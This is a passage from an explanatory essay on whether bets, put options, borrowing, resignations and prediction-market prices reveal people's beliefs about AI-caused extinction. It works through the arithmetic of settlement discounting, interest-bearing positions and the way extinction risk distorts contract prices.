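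One forum member argued that someone who expects the world to end within four years, and thinks money might prevent this, has good reason to spend everything and worry about his reputation only if the world survives. On this view, the more sincere the pessimist is, the less an optimist should rely on being repaid. Colbourn answered that only someone who didn't care about public disgrace would do that, and that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger. Grilo thought Colbourn's altruistic motives made him more likely to pay. He also expected the world to look about as risky at the end of 2027 as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would have no new reason to break his word.

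Colbourn found no good way to guarantee payment of larger sums. He could offer his house as collateral, but people with some legal advice had told him a court would probably not enforce the contract. An escrow agent, who holds the money until the bet is over, has to be trustworthy and ties up the funds. A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out automatically, would require him to deposit far more than he owed in case prices crashed. He preferred to pledge his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved, but admitted he could not expect strangers to take his word for it.

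In 2025 Colbourn made a third arrangement, this time with a written contract. Another donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised $7,500 in two instalments, due in July 2026 and January 2028, provided that more than a billion people were alive on each date. The donor published a template of the agreement for others to copy, but warned that it did not guarantee enforcement.

Several optimists offered to bet against Colbourn, one for up to six figures, and at these odds they would double their money in under four years if he paid. Large bets on doom are therefore rare partly because optimists need a guarantee that pessimists can't cheaply provide, so the small number of such bets is weak evidence that pessimists are insincere. The lack of a guarantee doesn't excuse pessimists from betting in the stock market, where exchanges and brokers make sure that the winner gets paid.

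### Why don't worried people bet against the stock market?

The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, has pressed this question for years. In his 2024 post *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, he asked why people who expect AI to destroy the world are not short the market (holding investments that gain when share prices fall). He listed ten replies he often heard, including "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?", and considered all of them wrong, at least as people usually gave them.

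A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put costs little and pays nothing unless the market collapses. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's savings in shares. Someone who turns out to be wrong can think of the cost as insurance he didn't need.

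Cowen argues that most routes to disaster include a stage when many people are frightened, and that share prices would fall then. The worrier could sell the puts at that stage and spend the money while it still buys things. This makes Cowen's challenge better than a demand to bet on extinction itself, because it avoids the worthless prize that stops Baccelli's election expert from betting.

Some people who fear AI answer that AI systems will control everything important before anyone becomes alarmed. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen points out that the person who says this is already alarmed. If the evidence has convinced that person, more evidence should convince other people, including investors. The blog Strange Loop Canon similarly concludes that someone who refuses to trade on his fear has to believe both that he is right and that he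 can't persuade anyone else. That position is awkward for a campaigner who expects to persuade governments to restrict AI, because he should also expect the shares of AI companies to fall when the restrictions come.

How much we can learn from someone's refusal to buy puts depends on the price of the puts. Suppose a one-year put pays $20 for each dollar spent if the market crashes and nothing otherwise, so it breaks even at a 5% chance of a crash. If the chance of a crash from ordinary causes is 3%, the buyer must believe that AI adds at least another 2 percentage points for the put to be worth buying.

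A woman who thinks doom is 20% likely over the next ten years, or about 2.2% a year, should refuse the puts if she expects half of the routes to doom to include a market panic that leaves time to sell. Fear of AI then adds only 1.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a payout, and she expects to get back 82 cents on average for each dollar. A man who agrees with her about panics but thinks doom is 50% likely over ten years, or about 6.7% a year, should buy them because he expects to get back about $1.27 for each dollar. False alarms would help both of them, since a put pays out whether or not the fear is justified.

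Cowen adds that a buyer who pays from savings loses nothing if the world ends suddenly, because he would never have spent the money. This is true but makes little difference here, since even the man puts the chance of a sudden end in any one year at about 3%.

Cowen's challenge is therefore a fair test of people who think doom is likely, close and preceded by visible trouble. Anyone who rejects any one of these three claims can decline the puts without being insincere. Strange Loop Canon was at first sympathetic to Cowen but conceded in the end that someone who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on.

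An investor who correctly predicts a catastrophe can still lose money by getting the date wrong. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, imagines an investor who predicts a collapse between 2028 and 2030. Those years bring a boom instead, he loses his money, and a rogue AI destroys everything in 2032. Cowen replies that nobody needs an option that lasts ten years, because the investor can keep buying short ones. But repeated purchases are expensive. One writer who tried to turn Cowen's advice into a real trade looked at a fund that profits when markets expect large price swings. It had lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. The panic at the start of the Covid pandemic lifted it only to its level of about three and a half years earlier, so anyone who had bought it before then was still losing money.

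### Prices that rise until the end

Many people who fear AI expect it to make companies enormously profitable first. Cowen quotes the science writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI greatly boosts the economy, with a smaller but serious chance that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks betting against shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Shapira (2026), who hosts the show Doom Debates and puts the chance of extinction by about 2050 at 50%, expects AI to be the best thing that has ever happened to the economy until it stops listening to humans. He calls this path the "Icarus curve". He gave his investment advice on an investing show, under the heading "Going Long Until Doom".

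Yglesias (2026) says in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that most of the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety was optimistic. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay only if the whole market rises rapidly. They believe that AI will transform the world and may then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias argues that, in financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He still finds it a little embarrassing that they invest so much like people who expect AI to go well.

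These replies explain why a worried person might own shares, but they don't quite answer Cowen. He asks people only to add some puts, not to sell their shares. He also points out that holding shares proves little about a person's forecast, because shares earn a normal return even if their owner's theory is wrong. Worried people's profits on Nvidia support their view that AI would become powerful, but an investor who expected no danger would have made the same profits. Shapira's position is consistent only if he expects few market panics before the end. In that case the puts would lose money every year and then become worthless along with everything else.

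Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* argues that buying protection against extinction is pointless because nobody would be left to pay out. That is correct for a contract that pays when humanity dies, but Cowen's puts pay earlier. The column also reports that worries about hacking with AI have helped push up shares in the security company CrowdStrike, which more than doubled in six months. This supports Cowen's view that markets can react to AI risks, though investors who expect more hacking may still fail to notice a coming extinction in time.

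### How much should a pessimist borrow?

In Caplan's version of the challenge, sincere pessimists would borrow massively. But a borrower who survives has to repay the loan with interest at a time when she will need money as much as anyone else.

Suppose that a woman spends $50,000 a year and can borrow at 5% after inflation, repaying everything after 3.7 years. Each borrowed dollar then costs her $1.20. Suppose also that equal percentage changes in her spending matter equally to her, and that she has no other reason to prefer money now. She should borrow an amount B such that

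1 / (50,000 + B) = (1 − p) × 1.2 / (50,000 − 1.2 × B).

The left side is what another dollar is worth to her this year, and the right side is what she expects to give up for it in the year she repays.

| Her probability of doom before repayment | Amount she should borrow | Left to spend in the year of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | nothing | $50,000 |
| 20% | $900 | $48,900 |
| 50% | $11,000 | $36,700 |
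| 90% | $33,000 | $10,000 |
| 99% | $41,000 | $1,100 |

She should borrow nothing if she thinks doom is less than about 17% likely. At 20%, she should borrow so little that nobody would notice. Spreading the repayments over many years would let her borrow more, but still only about $2,100 at 20%. She should borrow "massively" only if her probability is very high.

The date attached to a forecast matters as much as the probability. Shapira's 50% by 2050 is just under 3% a year if the risk is spread evenly, and about 10% over the 3.7 years of this loan, so he has no reason to take it. As a rule of thumb, a pessimist gains from borrowing only if the annual risk of extinction she believes in is higher than the interest rate after inflation. A probability that sounds alarming over several decades often implies an annual risk too low for that.

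The same arithmetic applies to people who worried about nuclear war. A commenter on the social network X asked whether they were hypocrites for not making extreme financial decisions, and presumably they were not. Shapira puts the risk of nuclear catastrophe at about 1% a year, and someone who believed in a risk of that size should not have borrowed at 5% anyway. The comparison is therefore a good defence of people with moderate fears, but not of someone who claims that doom is 90% likely within four years.

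A few people do claim to be almost certain that humanity will soon be extinct. *You can't really bet on doom* retells a story by the psychologist Paul Bloom, who heard a computer science professor give a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct in about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. A comment under the essay offers a possible answer, which is that someone who sees a 95% chance that the universe will disappear should plan for the other 5%, because retirement savings are only useful in that case. This justifies some saving, but each dollar saved has only a 5% chance of being useful. Someone with that belief should therefore save much less than a colleague who expects to grow old, and it is fair to ask the professor whether he does.

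The essay's best argument for the professor is that people seldom change their habits to fit their beliefs about death. It reports that people who receive a fatal diagnosis make only moderate changes to their investments and donations and, apart from medical costs, spend much as before. Few observers would conclude that these patients don't believe their doctors. The comparison is imperfect because a dying person may want to leave savings to her family, and nobody inherits anything after an extinction. But it shows that someone can sincerely expect to die early and still save as usual.

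Social pressure also discourages pessimists from behaving as Caplan asks. A campaigner who spends her pension on a farewell tour and a bunker will look less serious to the officials she wants to convince, and could lose the influence she cares about most. The essay suggests that she should work to prevent the disaster instead, and observes that many of the best-known pessimists already do.

### Sacrifices other than bets

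People who devote their careers or savings to a cause also make sacrifices for their beliefs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months to keep their shares, so Coxon gave up all of his. A commentary in Fortune (2026) said that he was putting his money where his mouth is.

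The sacrifice is good evidence against the suspicion that people at AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and their shares more valuable. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. A sincere pessimist would also find the sacrifice easier than a bluffer would, because shares that could fund a comfortable old age are worth less to someone who doubts he will live that long. Tabarrok's argument for bets relies on the same difference between sincere people and bluffers. Most researchers who had earlier resigned over safety did so after years of work and, Mills presumes, after their shares had vested.

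Coxon's resignation has no odds attached, so nobody can calculate a break-even probability from it. Someone who thinks extinction is 2% likely might refuse on principle to help build the technology, while someone who thinks it is 30% likely might stay. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. Someone could resign over that worry even if they thought the danger was quite low. People also leave new jobs for reasons they keep private.

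Coxon may also have valued the audience. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and giving up the shares removed the most obvious objection to his message. Someone who mainly wanted influence would have had a reason to leave before the shares vested, much as Colbourn had a reason to bet a large sum. Coxon also still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares probably made the loss easier to bear, and he could still profit from enthusiasm about AI through them.

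Coxon's colleagues show that acts like resigning are only loosely related to beliefs. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), as agreeing with Coxon. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and says the company has no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe. He has not resigned. Another article in Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. They gave up far less by signing than Coxon did by resigning, but staying in their jobs does not show that they fear AI less than he does. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best, and someone who believes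 that and works on making its models safe may think leaving is more dangerous than staying.

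## How does a long wait for payment distort a market price?

In a prediction market, many traders with money at stake arrive at one public price, whereas private bets and resignations reflect the circumstances of a few people. But reading that price as a probability ignores how long traders must wait to be paid. This does little harm when the wait is a few weeks, but when it is several years, the wait can matter more to a trader than the probability does. The resulting gap between price and probability is called settlement discounting.

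### Locked money

The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, whose traders pay in cryptocurrency. On both, each contract has a buyer of "yes" and a buyer of "no", whose payments add up to $1. If "yes" costs 30 cents, "no" costs 70. The platform holds the dollar until the contract settles and then gives it to the winner. This largely removes the risk that the loser won't pay, which made large private bets on catastrophe hard to arrange, but neither trader can use the money in the meantime.

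If a trader could safely earn a yearly rate r elsewhere, a sure dollar in T years is worth

δ = (1 + r)^−T

dollars to her today. Unlike the rates used for the private bets, r makes no allowance for inflation, because the contract pays a fixed number of dollars however much prices rise. At 4%, δ is about 96 cents for one year, 89 cents for 3.1 years and 38 cents for 25 years.

In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) found such a discount even in contracts whose outcome everyone already knew. One Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the town of Kostyantynivka by the end of August 2025. Once it was clear that Russia had not, holders of "no" only had to wait for Polymarket to settle the contract and pay them $1. Some sold at 99.9 cents to get their cash a few hours sooner. The median trade by the hundred most active buyers of such already-decided contracts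 earned the equivalent of 6.2% a year.

### Prices at which nobody trades

Suppose that a trader gives the event probability π, cares only about her average gain and holds any contract until it settles. A "yes" is worth πδ to her today, so she buys it only if its price p is below πδ. A "no" costs 1 − p and is worth (1 − π)δ, so she buys it only if

p > 1 − (1 − π)δ.

At any price between these two limits she does nothing. The width of the range is

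1 − (1 − π)δ − πδ = 1 − δ,

which doesn't depend on her belief. The table shows the range at r = 4%.

| Her probability | 1 year to settlement | 3.1 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–4 cents | 0–11 | 0–32 | 0–62 |
| 10% | 10–13 cents | 9–20 | 7–39 | 4–66 |
| 50% | 48–52 cents | 44–56 | 34–66 | 19–81 |

The first row describes an event that everyone thinks impossible. With one year to run, the price of "yes" can reach about 4 cents before anyone gains by betting against it. The limit is 11 cents with 3.1 years to run and 62 cents with 25 years. The 25-year limit is so high because someone betting against a price of 60 cents would have to pay 40 cents for a "no" and wait 25 years for $1. At 4% interest, the same 40 cents would grow to $1.07 in that time.

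The price of an impossible event could also be zero, but it is more likely to be near the top of the range. A few people may want to buy "yes" as a joke or a gamble, and each of them needs somebody to buy the matching "no". People who bet for profit won't do that until "no" is cheap enough to return 4% a year. A little frivolous demand can therefore raise the price from zero to the top of the range, where these bettors start buying "no" and make it hard to push the price higher.

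A long wait can also stop trade altogether. Let the buyer of "yes" give the event probability h and the buyer of "no" give it probability l. They will pay at most hδ and (1 − l)δ, and together they have to put up $1. Both can expect to gain only if

h − l > (1 + r)^T − 1.

If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, two traders' probabilities must differ by more than 4 percentage points for both to expect a better return from a contract that settles in one year. The required difference rises to 13 points for 3.1 years and 48 for ten years. Beyond about 17.7 years it exceeds 100 points, so no price would attract both sides, even if one trader were certain that the event will happen and the other were certain that it won't. Anyone who trades in such a market must plan to sell early or have a motive other than the payout.

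### What happened on Intrade

Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, identified two effects of locking up money: fewer people trade, and the price becomes biased because the two sides risk different amounts. Suppose the true probability of an event is 20%. If "yes" trades at 18 cents, a buyer ties up 18 cents and expects to gain 2, a return of 11%. If "yes" trades at 22 cents, a buyer of "no" ties up 78 cents for the same expected gain, a return of less than 3%. Traders therefore correct an underpriced long shot much more readily than an overpriced one, so long shots tend to cost too much and favourites too little.

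In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) derived the same pull towards 50 cents from a model of impatient traders. They tested it on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a platform that has since closed. The markets covered sports, politics and other events, and each ran for about a month or longer.

Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the gap between price and frequency was wider, with frequencies of 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was also stronger when more than 100 days remained, as the model predicts, although estimates that far ahead were imprecise for some types of market.

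Ordinary interest can't explain errors that large. The average market in the data lasted 205 days. If an event with a 15.3% probability costs 20 cents, a buyer of "no" pays 80 cents for something worth 84.7 cents, a return of about 11% a year over that period. A buyer of "yes" who pays 80 cents for an 87.4% chance earns about 17% a year. Either the traders wanted far more than bank interest, or something other than the wait also moved the prices.

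Page and Clemen leave both possibilities open. A simple strategy of buying contracts above 50 cents and selling those below earned 9.55% on average in the later half of their data, but a discount rate of 25% would have cancelled the gain. They suggest that some traders discount this heavily because they can't gamble again with locked money, and that skilled traders miss profits elsewhere while their money is locked. The bias persisted even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000.

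Page and Clemen's model failed at extreme prices. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody who trades for profit should buy "yes" above 95 cents with a year to go, or "no" when "yes" costs less than 5 cents. But people did trade at such prices. Page and Clemen suspect that some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence people who watched the price. If so, the very low prices relevant to remote dangers may come from the traders whose motives have least to do with probability.

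### Measuring the discount on Polymarket

Gebele and Matthes tried to directly measure the cost of waiting. They started with all of the more than 320,000 markets that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025. They kept active markets that were open for at least two weeks and had one side at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. These included contracts on whether the Earth is flat and whether US inflation would pass 10% in 2025.

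For each length of wait, they selected the highest prices, reasoning that nobody seriously doubted those outcomes. Any gap between these prices and the $1 payout should then be mostly compensation for waiting to be paid. They expressed this gap as a yearly return and called it the annualized settlement wedge. It averaged 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9%, depending on how strictly they defined the highest prices.

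Gebele and Matthes then tested how much of the apparent miscalibration the wedge could explain. Contracts priced at 90 cents or more were underpriced, and the underpricing grew by 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days before settlement, or about 6 cents a year. Correcting the prices for the wedge reduced this rate by 48%, 60% or 88%, again depending on the definition. When they corrected each group of events with a wedge estimated only from other events, the reductions were slightly larger, at 56% to 93%.

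The 88% is probably too high. A larger wedge raises distant prices more, so it automatically removes more of a gap that grows with time. Gebele and Matthes also acknowledge that their estimate of the wedge includes any real doubt about an outcome, which makes it too high. Their choice of markets may also have exaggerated the original slope. They left out markets in which a near-certain price later reversed sharply, but traders could not have known in advance which ones would. A contract with a year to run has more time to reverse than one with a month, so leaving out reversals makes distant contracts in particular look underpriced.

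The correction also did less in a larger sample of prices. It reduced the squared gap between prices and actual frequencies by 20% for contracts with more than 180 days to run, but by only about 1% for those with less than 30 days. The study is good evidence that waiting lowers the prices of near-certain contracts by a few per cent a year, but much weaker evidence that waiting explains most long-range errors.

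### A market on the return of Jesus Christ

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months "no" cost around 96 cents, which implies about a 4% chance of the Second Coming if the price is read as a probability. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (Neyman, 2025), the AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman considered whether the people buying "yes" were true believers, were betting as a joke, or hoped that Polymarket would settle the market wrongly. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* reports that he rejected all three explanations in favour of one from his friend Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader.

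According to Richardson's theory, people who buy "yes" expect holders of "no" to need cash later. Neyman gives an example in the discussion under his post. One trader buys "yes" for 3 cents, and another buys the matching "no" for 97. In November, the second trader sees a much better bet on the New York mayoral election, but her money is tied up, so she sells her "no" for 95 cents. "Yes" now costs 5 cents, and the first trader can sell for a 2-cent profit without believing that Jesus will return.

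Neyman had seen this happen before with a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky. It cost 0.3 cents in late October 2024 and rose to about 1.5 cents on election day, because people who had bet against her needed cash for other election bets. Neyman put her real chance at 0.1%, so the price was briefly about fifteen times the probability. Ordinary interest can't have caused the rise, since the wait was almost over. Neyman adds that deposits can take days to reach Polymarket, while a good bet may last only minutes, so cash already on the platform can be worth much more than cash in a bank.

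The theory explains why someone would pay for "yes", but ordinary interest explains why other traders didn't push the price down. One reader of Neyman's post pointed out that "no" then cost 97.3 cents with nine months to go, a return of about 3.7% a year. A one-year US Treasury bill paid about 4%, with less risk. Someone who was certain that Jesus would not return and could buy Treasury bills therefore had no financial reason to buy "no" and push the price of "yes" lower.

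This explanation gets weaker as settlement approaches. A "no" that still cost 97 cents with a month to go would pay about 44% a year, and interest on savings can't explain why traders wouldn't buy it.

Neyman may have been too quick to dismiss the other explanations, none of which requires traders to believe in the event. Several readers thought that plenty of people would spend a few hundred dollars on the joke. Others noted that Polymarket rewards traders for posting offers, and when a price is below 10 cents, they must offer to buy both sides to qualify. Some traders therefore bid for "yes" on events they consider impossible. The fear of a wrong settlement also had some basis, since readers cited a market that had settled "yes" on a minerals deal with Ukraine that had not been made. Neyman thought the market he was discussing was conspicuous enough that Polymarket would overrule a wrong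 result.

Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people put some $3.3 million over the year into a market on whether Jesus would return. Those who bet that he would not made an annual gain of 5.5%, a little more than Treasury bills paid, as one would expect if traders wanted compensation for trusting the platform.

A successor market took bets on whether Jesus would return before 2027, and "yes" cost about 2.5 cents early in 2026. Polymarket then opened a second market on whether that price would be above 5 cents during one specific hour in February. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) describes how traders bought "yes" to influence the second market and drove the price up to 4.7 cents. Polymarket publicised the rise on X as an increase in the odds.

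With "yes" at 4.7 cents, a bet on "no" paid about 5.6% a year until the end of December. That was better than a savings account, but not by enough to attract a rush of people selling "yes". When a long wait leaves little reward for correcting a price, traders can move it cheaply for reasons unrelated to the question.

### Does paying interest remove the error?

Antweiler suggested that the market operator should invest traders' money for them, in portfolios that suit their different attitudes to risk. Kalshi and Polymarket have adopted a simpler version, paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4% (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). Kalshi's rate can change, and Gebele and Matthes note that Polymarket pays interest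 only on selected long-dated markets.

If the platform pays a rate i, only the difference between i and the return available elsewhere still deters a trader. The discount factor becomes roughly

δ = ((1 + i) / (1 + r))^T.

The table shows how high "yes" can then stand on an event that everyone thinks impossible.

| Return available elsewhere | Interest on the position | 1 year | 3.1 years | 25 years |
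|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 4 cents | 11 cents | 62 cents |
| 4% | 3.25% | 0.7 cents | 2 cents | 17 cents |
| 7% | 3.25% | 3.5 cents | 10 cents | 59 cents |

Over a few years, interest almost eliminates the range for someone who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account. For someone who can earn 7% elsewhere, the range is nearly as wide as it would be for a saver who gets no interest.

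Maresca argues that we can't yet tell from real markets whether interest improves prices, because too few distant contracts have settled since the platforms began paying it. He therefore simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders run on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. The traders were told to maximise their final wealth and to accept either high or medium risk. Each started with $10,000 and a private clue to the true probability, which was 5% in half of the markets and 95% in the rest. The clue was the result of 200 random draws made with that probability.

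After ten rounds of trading, the traders could invest their remaining cash at a safe 4% a year or in a risky asset that returned 10% on average. Half of the markets settled after four days and the other half after two years. Half of the markets in each group paid interest on contracts at the safe rate.

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
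| Share of traders' wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between best offers to buy and to sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The two-year wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that. However, this result depends heavily on how the final price is measured. Maresca used the last trade, as Kalshi does. When he instead used the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, as Polymarket does, the wait added only about 0.4 points, which he could not distinguish from chance. The effect on participation was much larger and clearer. Interest brought most of the money back into the distant markets, although the gap between buy and sell offers stayed nearly as wide.

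The error was also far smaller than theory had led Maresca to expect. His extension of Antweiler's model predicted that a 5% event two years away would trade at about 11 cents, 6 points too high. By the formula above, a trader who gives the event a 5% chance wouldn't trade at any price between 4.6 and 12.2 cents. The predicted price was near the top of that range, while the simulated prices stayed near the true probability. The range shows how far a price can drift before it pays to correct it, but it doesn't predict where the price will settle.

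Maresca suggests that earlier research overstated the distortion, partly because distant events are also harder to predict. But his simulation may understate it, because it included nobody who bet as a joke, loved gambling or wanted to impress an audience, and those people are the most likely to push the price of a long shot to the top of its range. He also left out cautious traders, because they rarely traded in trial runs.

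Evidence from real markets agrees with the simulation but is hard to interpret. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, and that the difference is clearest when settlement is far off. Interest could explain this, but so could differences in users, fees and settlement rules.

### What interest leaves in place

The platforms pay interest on a contract's current market value, not on what the trader paid for it. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250 instead of $500. A Treasury bill bought with the same money would still earn interest on the full $500.

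Fees widen the range of prices at which nobody trades. If each purchase costs an extra cent, a trader needs "yes" to be a cent cheaper before she buys it, and the same is true of "no", so the range grows by 2 cents. When traders think an event is 1% likely, a one-cent fee can matter more than a year's interest.

Traders also have to trust the platform for as long as they hold a contract. A 1% yearly chance that it fails, freezes withdrawals or settles the question wrongly has about the same effect as adding one percentage point to r. With 3.1 years to run and no interest, this raises the price limit for an impossible event from 11 to about 14 cents. A platform that pays only the same interest as a safe government bond does not compensate traders for that risk.

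The chance to sell early has mixed effects. A trader who expects others to adopt her view within six months doesn't have to wait ten years for a payout, so she may trade at prices the simple model rules out. But her profit then depends on what others will pay in six months, and they will discount for the rest of the wait. Buyers of "yes" in the Jesus market relied on early sales, and their trades made the price less informative about the event.

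On questions with several possible answers, though not on single yes-or-no questions, Polymarket can release money early without paying interest. Suppose eight candidates compete for one office. If a trader holds "no" on seven of them, at least six of her contracts will pay. On many such markets, Polymarket lets her exchange the seven for $6 in cash and a "yes" on the eighth candidate. Only one of her seven contracts then ties up money, so the discount on each should shrink to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain prices in these markets were closer to $1, especially when the question had many possible answers.

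Paying interest on only some markets could make prices in the others less accurate. A trader who holds both "yes" and "no" in a market that pays 4% interest earns that return whatever the outcome, so she may demand a higher return before tying up money in a market that pays no interest. Gebele and Matthes raise this possibility but have not yet clearly seen it in Polymarket's prices.

### How far can a reader correct a quoted price?

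Dividing a price by δ makes sense for near-certain contracts, which is where Gebele and Matthes do it. At r = 4%, a contract that costs 94 cents with a year to run corresponds to a probability of about 98%. For a long shot, the same step goes in the wrong direction. It raises 4 cents to 4.2%, when the price is more likely to be too high than too low. Applying the correction to the 96-cent "no" contract instead gives a "yes" probability of 1 − 0.96 × 1.04, or about 0.2%.

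The two answers differ because the platforms force the prices of "yes" and "no" to add up to $1 today, although the pair won't pay out that $1 until later. If each side traded at its discounted value, the two prices would add up to δ. One commenter on Neyman's post suggested allowing this, since the ratio of the two prices would then reveal the true odds. As long as the prices must add up to $1, at least one side costs more than its discounted value, and we can't tell which from the price.

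A reader can still work out which beliefs would give a trader no reason to move the price. Rearranging the two limits gives a lowest probability of 1 − (1 − p) / δ and a highest of p / δ. At 4%, with no interest on the position, these are:

| Quoted price | 1 year to settlement | 3.1 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1–5% | 0–6% | 0–7% |
| 20 cents | 17–21% | 10–23% | 0–30% |
| 50 cents | 48–52% | 44–56% | 26–74% |
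| 90 cents | 90–94% | 89–100% | 85–100% |

If the platform pays 3.25% interest, the range for a 20-cent contract with 3.1 years to run narrows from 10–23% to about 18–20%. Anyone who quotes a long-range price should therefore first check whether that market pays interest.

The right value of r is uncertain. Gebele and Matthes's estimates of 3% to 7% are a reasonable starting point for Polymarket contracts that don't pay interest. But the discount varied over time and had little connection with Treasury yields, so a bond yield will not give the right rate for a particular day. On election day in 2024, the Treasury yield would have been far too low.

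The ranges also don't allow for fees, joke bets or traders who want to move the price. For mid-priced contracts that settle within a year, the ranges are so narrow that the wait hardly matters. For a cheap contract that settles in several years, the lower limit is zero, so the price can at most indicate an upper limit on the probability traders assign to the event. If "yes" costs 5 cents with 3.1 years to run, people who thought the event more than about 6% likely would have a reason to buy, as long as a dollar would still be worth having if the event happened.

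## What do market prices for catastrophes mean?

A "yes" contract on extinction, like an ordinary private bet on it, is worth nothing to someone who plans to hold it until it settles, whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 99%. She could still buy it hoping to sell at a higher price during a scare, but she would then be betting on other traders' moods, as buyers in the Jesus market did when they hoped to sell early.

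The decision to buy "no" can also be independent of the buyer's beliefs about extinction. A buyer who would otherwise have saved the money can ignore extinction, as Caplan could in his bet with Yudkowsky, and ask only whether "no" pays better than the bank. With 3.1 years to run and interest at 4%, "no" pays better once "yes" costs more than 11 cents, whether the buyer thinks extinction is 50% likely or impossible.

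Her fear matters only if she would otherwise have spent the money straight away. In that case, she should buy "no" only if "yes" costs more than about 56 cents.

A price of 5 cents is compatible with almost any mix of beliefs among the traders. As of 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket had no contract on human extinction, perhaps partly for this reason.

### Prices that leave out extinction

The same problem affects contracts on other events, because traders who care about their winnings should price those contracts as if humanity will survive. As an analogy, suppose a contract pays $1 if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels every trade and returns everyone's money. The chance of a winning roll is one half, but the fair price is 60 cents because three of the five rolls that settle the contract win. At that price, a buyer gains 40 cents on three faces and loses 60 cents on two, so the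 gains and losses balance.

Extinction before settlement has the same effect as the roll of 1. Someone who buys "yes" at price p gains 1 − p if the event happens and humanity survives, and loses p if the event doesn't happen and humanity survives. Her average gain is

P(event and survival) × (1 − p) − P(no event and survival) × p,

which is zero when

p = P(event and survival) / P(survival).

This is the probability of the event given that humanity survives until the contract pays. If she would otherwise have saved the money she stakes, extinction has the same effect on her as a refund, because she would have lost the use of the money anyway. If she would otherwise have spent it, she will pay at most 50 cents for "yes" in the die example and 33 cents for "no", so she won't trade when the price of "yes" is between 50 and 67 cents. A long wait for payment produces a similar range.

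The table applies the formula to a trader with savings, ignoring the wait.

| Event before settlement | Her probability | Risk of extinction if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Price she thinks fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain party wins an election | 40% | 5% | 5% | 40 cents |
| Governments ban the most advanced AI | 20% | 1% | 5% | 21 cents |
| Someone builds superintelligent AI | 30% | 50% | 0% | 18 cents |
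| Someone builds superintelligent AI | 30% | 90% | 0% | 4 cents |

A contract on an event unrelated to extinction trades at the event's true probability. The price is slightly too high if the event makes survival more likely, and too low if it threatens survival. In the last row, the trader thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will build superintelligent AI soon, and she expects it to kill everyone. But an observer who saw her refuse to pay 5 cents for the contract would conclude that she doubts anyone will build it soon. Yudkowsky's $10 bet on a superintelligence that spares the world is ambiguous in the same way.

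Yudkowsky pointed out the problem himself in a comment on Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. Manifold's traders bet with mana, a play currency they can't cash out. Yudkowsky wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The market therefore covers only the cases where AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold can still settle the question, which he thought was not very likely. The price was 5% in March 2025, but that isn't an upper limit on how likely traders thought an AI catastrophe was.

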